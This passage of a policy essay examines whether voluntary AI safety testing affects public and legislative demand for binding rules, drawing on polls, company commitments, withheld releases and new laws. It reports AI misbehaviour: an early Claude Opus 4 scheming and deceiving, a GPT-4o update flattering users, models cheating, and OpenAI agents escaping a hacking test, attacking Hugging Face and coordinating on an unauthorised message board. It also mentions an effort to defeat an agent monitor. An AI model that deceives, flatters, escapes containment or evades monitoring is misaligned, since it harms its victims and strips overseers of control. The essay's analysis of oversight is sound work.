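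This small gap is a reason to doubt that the public will insist on binding rules. Many people who want safe AI seem fairly relaxed about who makes the rules, so convincing company rules might satisfy them. But the experiment did not cover tests of the most advanced models, and it described the companies' rules as regulation, so some respondents may have imagined something stricter than the promises AI companies make.

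American polls that present the choice more directly find a larger gap. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between paired policies.

| Policy offered | Support | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required government review of the most capable models | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government | 62% | Standards led by companies | 24% |
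| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 21% | Mandatory safety standards | 66% |

Required review was less popular among voters under 35, half of whom preferred it. The survey used online panels that people choose to join, so its participants may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct.

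In the last two rows of the table, most voters preferred a ban to no regulation, but only about a fifth preferred it to mandatory standards. The institute found the same pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Many people apparently choose a strict measure because they dislike having no rules, and would accept something milder. But the milder option in these questions was still compulsory, so the results don't show that a voluntary one would appeal as much. When voters had to choose between required and voluntary review, most chose required review.

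Other surveys find strong demand for regulation. In March 2026, 59% of American adults wanted AI to be much more regulated, compared with 44% for cryptocurrency and 33% for oil and gas, according to YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026). Another 20% wanted AI to be somewhat more regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

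*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults about specific rules. Of those surveyed, 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results, and 89% supported independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed. Slightly fewer, 80%, wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system. Most respondents therefore seem to want testing to have legal consequences.

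### Why the polls leave the question open

None of these polls shows whether voluntary testing reduces support for a law, because none compares people who know about existing tests with people who don't. If 65% of voters prefer required review, the figure might have been 75% if companies had never volunteered for testing, or 55% if evaluators had never published an alarming result.

Trends over time don't show whether visible safety measures weaken demand for binding rules either. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which 73% favoured mandatory safety measures and 7% favoured no regulation. The 2026 figures are similar, at 78% and 8%, but the mandatory option in the earlier poll also required approval from a government board before deployment, which may have put some people off. Even with identical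 wording, opinion could have stayed level because growing alarm about AI cancelled out the reassurance from voluntary measures.

Voluntary measures have not eliminated Americans' demand for AI laws, and a fall of 10 percentage points from 89% would still leave a large majority in favour. These measures could do more damage by weakening support for laws among officials, or by making the subject less urgent to people who would still tell a pollster that they support a law. Legislators often ignore popular policies that few voters care much about.

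An experiment on AI would be fairly simple. Researchers could divide people at random into five groups and then ask all of them how strongly they support a licensing law. One group would read nothing about testing. The others would read that:

- every leading AI company lets outsiders test its models
- half of the leading companies do
- every leading company does, but each may release a model whatever the result
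- every leading company does, and a recent test found a model deceiving its users

Comparing the groups would separate the effect of having a testing programme from the effects of its breadth, its lack of legal force and an alarming result. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

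The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a difference of 10 points would take 144 people per group, or 720 altogether, fewer than the AI Policy Institute surveyed in two days. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take 1,600 people per group, which a large funder could still afford. Researchers would learn more by also surveying legislative staff, though they would probably struggle to recruit enough to detect a small effect.

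Until someone runs such an experiment, confident claims in either direction go beyond the evidence.

### How far the environmental results apply to AI

Much depends on whether AI companies' safety measures appear to cover the whole industry, because Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect in that case. There is little evidence on this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023. That number of signatories suggests broad participation, at least among American companies, but the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen were not among them.

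Participation looks much narrower in practice. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the average company scored 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores cover only public information, so some companies may have done more than they revealed.

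If people judged the programme by these results, they would see it as one that only part of the industry had joined, which should weaken support for regulation less. But few people read a scoring of 16 companies, and most probably form their impression from the announcement. The 2023 announcement came from the White House and involved Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so someone who knew only the biggest names in AI could easily have thought that the whole industry had joined. Whether the famous companies sign may therefore matter more than how many companies sign.

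Public comparisons could counteract this impression. Gray Swan's tracker shows that some developers' models cheat far more often than others, a difference that a joint pledge hides. The environmental evidence suggests that a ranking that names the worst performers would be less likely to weaken support for a law than a pledge that every company signs, though nobody has tested this.

The credibility of the companies' promises also seems limited for now. Soon after the White House announcement, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* found that most Americans supported the companies' commitments, but many did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly. In the 2026 Verasight survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. If people react as the Swiss did,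 this distrust should limit how much the promises reduce demand for laws.

But a third of the people Verasight surveyed said they didn't know enough to judge the companies' motives, so better evaluations could still change public opinion. As more companies allow independent testing, keep their promises and publish the results, their voluntary system will become broader and more credible. In the experiments, support for regulation fell most when voluntary systems had those qualities. Reformers may therefore have more to fear from a good voluntary system than from today's uneven one, especially if it prevents ordinary failures but leaves rare catastrophic ones to each company's discretion.

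## What testing has led to in companies and in law

As long as safety measures are voluntary, each company decides what to do about a bad test result. Supporters of testing still expect results to change companies' decisions and voluntary tests to become binding rules in time. Enough has happened since 2023 to check both predictions.

### If-then commitments in practice

If-then commitments were supposed to give test results consequences without a law. METR, then called ARC Evals, described the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". A company names an ability that its current safeguards could not contain, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests its models often enough to notice signs of the ability before a model has it. Once a model has the ability, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further, or stop if it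 can't.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's comparison of published policies covered twelve companies.

The commitments have sometimes worked as intended. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI took similar precautions for its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted without firm evidence of danger, so they were more cautious than a rule that presumes a model safe until a test proves otherwise would require.

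The promise to pause training was less durable. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, days before stricter safeguards took effect, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if rivals continued. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

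This is roughly what reformers predicted. Anthropic kept the commitment when it required precautions the company could manage, and rewrote the part that could have stopped the company. But under the new version, Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which give outsiders a specific argument to challenge. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of the first report that dealt with automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

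### Releases withheld, delayed or restricted

What a company does with a finished model matters more than its policy. In the main cases since 2023, leading American developers held something back for several reasons.

| Model | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Incident: users found that it flattered them |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An outside evaluator advised against using it, and Anthropic released a later version | Test, at least in part |
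| OpenAI's open-weight models, July 2025 | OpenAI delayed them by a few weeks | Need for more tests, with no bad result announced |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | Anthropic limited access to selected organisations | Test |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew them for nearly three weeks | Government |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited the initial release | Government |
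| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks | The company's own safety standard |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release until its misuse filters improve | The company's own judgment of its safeguards |

Alfour, who wants to stop funding evaluations, knows of no release that an outside evaluation blocked or postponed. An early version of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to a counterexample. Apollo Research found that this version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it even inside Anthropic. Anthropic judged that further training had largely removed the problem and released a later version, which Apollo had not tested. Companies seldom release early versions, so Apollo's advice may have improved the model without delaying its release.

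OpenAI's tests failed to catch sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o. The update did well on automated tests and trial users liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it after users complained.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best example of a test changing a major commercial decision. Before release, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit serious software flaws, so it limited access mainly to organisations that could use the model to repair widely used software. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had discovered that advanced models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports him saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June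 and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. But the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Managers acted because the result worried them, and other managers might have acted differently.

The training delay is harder to classify. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security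 work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in a 26 October filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A law that protects shareholders therefore makes this safety claim easier to believe, though it doesn't let anyone check whether the extra weeks achieved their purpose.

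According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for the speed of its own research, which the company reaches when AI helps it make two years' progress in one year. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The worry is that each model will help build the next one sooner, leaving people less time to check that the new model is safe.

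In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and it considered a higher figure plausible.

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing around 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence came from an index that combines benchmark scores:

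acceleration = yearly growth of the index since October 2025 / yearly growth before then ≈ 1.9

The excerpts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* give the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

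In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

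METR published both papers on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that an outside evaluation changed the company's official position, although Anthropic had already decided to delay training, and on the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company analysis of the same question within weeks. METR's researchers had been meeting Anthropic staff throughout the autumn, so their findings could have influenced these decisions before publication, but Anthropic might also have reached the same conclusion alone.

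The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but METR could not overrule the redactions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a road map for others to go faster".

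That defence is reasonable, since publishing how to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. But it justifies withholding the evidence from competitors and the public, not from a government. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential records without publishing them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

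Anthropic did not veto or redact any part of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October, although it had the power to do both. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The November assessment drew on a much larger amount of secret material, so Anthropic had more to remove. When access is voluntary, evaluators who see more may often be able to publish a smaller share of what they see.

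### Evaluators inside companies, and the OpenAI dismissals

One way to give outside evaluators more access is to embed them in a company, where they can see roughly what its employees see. Amodei called on AI companies to accept this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI followed.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks both companies have done something useful but have not provided the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. By November, Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading developer to accept embedded evaluators, under an arrangement similar to bank supervision.

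Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during an investigation that summer.

According to Korbak, OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. All three believed the real reason was their safety work. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid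 to disagree openly.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes the full statement.

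In both accounts, the researchers' handling of information was at issue. The accounts differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them. Outsiders can't settle either point because OpenAI keeps employment matters private.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. There was no visible sign of this by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. However, some or all of that work may have been done before the dismissals. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe, but employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe may say less.

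Existing whistleblower law would not necessarily protect people who answer an outside evaluator's questions. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power to act, and a private evaluator such as METR is neither. A legal right of access for evaluators would also need to protect the people they question.

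### The Hugging Face incident

Korbak worked with METR on the investigation of the most serious failure so far of an AI company's controls, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents escaped during a test of hacking skills. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

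OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had suggested that one or two agents were responsible for the attack.

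This makes it hard to separate the effect of tests from the effect of incidents. A routine evaluation gave the agents the opportunity to escape, but people learned of the danger because there was a real victim, not because of a test score. Evaluators then established how large the danger was. Without investigators who could read thousands of agents' records, the public might still believe that only one or two agents had misbehaved.

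The incident also exposed a weakness in testing models only before release, because this model was never going to be released. METR had argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before deployment, and in a June 2026 progress report it favoured periodic assessments of whole companies.

Two members of Congress, one from each party, responded quickly by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models when the government orders it. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require companies to report only certain serious events that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Because the attack began during an evaluation, a company might not have to report a similar one.

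Calls for compulsory rules grew in September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI urged Congress on 9 September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Three days later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

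President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call to slow down. At the end of September, leaders of top AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company's blog post supporting binding rules may therefore be a poor guide to what its executives will support in a private meeting.

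### California from veto to audit law

California offers the best record of how evidence, lobbying and incidents affected a single legislature. SB 1047, which legislators passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

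Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

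ARC Evals had published its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude 18 months before Newsom's decision on the bill, and Britain's institute had been testing models for at least seven months. These results did not persuade him to sign it. Much of the AI industry also opposed the bill, so it is unclear whether better evidence would have changed his decision.

Newsom asked a group of experts to provide the missing analysis. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, completed in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more, that outsiders evaluate models, that developers report dangerous incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. The report said that evidence of severe risks had grown since its March draft, and it drew on tests by AI companies and outside researchers. The report is the strongest sign that measurement helped to prepare a law.

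Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The largest developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which a law covering only released models would miss. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

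SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, as supporters of if-then commitments had hoped, but it is much weaker than SB 1047. It requires no outside audit and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Companies still choose their own thresholds and can change them if they publish a justification. The evidence of danger grew between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, but the milder terms probably helped the law pass at least as much as the evidence did.

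A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its own policy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that developers may write one document for the law and follow another in practice. If so, legally requiring them to follow the first document would do little to enforce the promises in the second.

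California's laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets out how the state will approve independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires anyone who does certain AI audits to register with the state by January 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must keep their records for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company during the previous 12 months. Audits remain optional, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability.

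OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing. Newsom had asked for more analysis in 2024, but nine days after signing the bills he ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

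### What the European Union and New York require

The European Union's governments and parliament agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when the testing of advanced models had barely begun. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Legislators left the details for later, and a code of practice published in July 2025 supplied many of them.

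Signing the code is voluntary, but every developer the Act covers must meet the legal duties, and signing is a recognised way to show compliance. A signatory decides what levels of risk are acceptable, tests its models against them and doesn't proceed if the risk is too high. It must also use independent evaluators in most cases. The code thus makes something very like an if-then commitment part of a legal system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

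New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

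| Law | What it makes compulsory | Can officials stop a model under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw one |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing and following a safety framework, incident reports | No |
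| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registration and independence of auditors | No |

The EU can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. In the American state laws, the duty to publish has survived negotiation much more easily than the power to stop a release. Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring audits from 2028.

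### The federal government

The US government has blocked access to a model, but not under an AI safety law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

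This episode supports reformers who say that only a government can reliably hold back a finished product, but it is a poor model for the reform most of them want. Under a licensing law, a company would know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which results would lead officials to intervene, or whether officials would treat two companies with the same result alike.

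By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals otherwise differ considerably. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, which shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on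 how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR measured, the company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years:

18 months × 2 = 36 months of progress at the earlier rate

Regulators could therefore start with tests designed for much weaker models, unless someone kept updating the tests while the agency was still hiring.

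Amodei's proposals for legislation overlap with these bills. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who can block a model's release, training or internal use. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. In 2024 he had argued against legislation that was too prescriptive because the science was immature. He may have changed his position because the evidence improved over two years, because of a summer of incidents, or because he wants rules that also bind Anthropic's competitors.

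### Whether tests or incidents produced the rules

The main evidence that testing prepared the way for the rules is what the rules contain. SB 53 and the EU code require frameworks that closely resemble the ones companies had already written. California's experts cited test results when they recommended a law. The SAFE AI Act would give legal force to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted voluntarily. Similarly, Congress wrote an existing test into a new fuel economy standard.

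The rival account emphasises the timing and strength of the legal response. From 2023 to the end of 2025, while evaluators kept reporting worrying results, American legislators passed disclosure requirements and removed provisions that could have stopped a release. Proposals with real power to block models became prominent in the second half of 2026, after agents had attacked actual organisations. On this view, Leicht was right to worry that people would get used to alarming test results, and it took attacks with real victims to make them respond.

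Neither account fully fits the timing. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and Connecticut had approved its pilot scheme for verifiers in May. A later incident can't have given sponsors the idea for a bill they had already drafted, but they can still cite it to win votes, and it may decide whether the bill passes.

To measure the effects of testing and of the incident, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar places, including some without evaluators and some that had never heard of the incident. The available cases are far from allowing either comparison.

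| Place and period | Testing of advanced models | Major agent incident known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2023 | Very little | No | Political agreement on binding duties to test |
| Britain, to mid-2025 | Leading state institute | No | AI legislation still delayed |
| California, 2024 | Some | No | Veto |
| California, 2025 | More | No | Disclosure law |
| California, September 2026 | Much more | Yes | Rules for auditors, no duty to have an audit |
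| US Congress, to December 2026 | Much more | Yes | Three major proposals, none enacted |

Testing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding law. The EU agreed on one in 2023 without it, and Britain was not among the first to legislate despite its testing. Congress has not passed one even after an incident, so an incident doesn't guarantee a law either. The EU had a long tradition of regulating products and few leading AI companies that might object, while Congress faces heavy lobbying and a president who favours self-regulation. Differences like these could easily outweigh the effect of any test.

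The cases also influenced one another. New York's governor copied much of California's law, developers used similar frameworks everywhere, and legislators around the world read the same test results and heard about the same hack. The six rows in the table therefore give much less evidence than six independent experiments would. Even comparing California in 2024 with California in 2026 can't isolate one cause, because the tests, models, incidents and bills all changed together.

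Records of how particular people reached their decisions could reduce the uncertainty. Drafts and correspondence from legislators' offices would show which clauses existed before July 2026 and which evidence their sponsors cited. Company minutes would show whether a test result reached the people deciding on a release, and what they did next. Most of the companies' records are private, so researchers would need the companies' consent or a law granting access.
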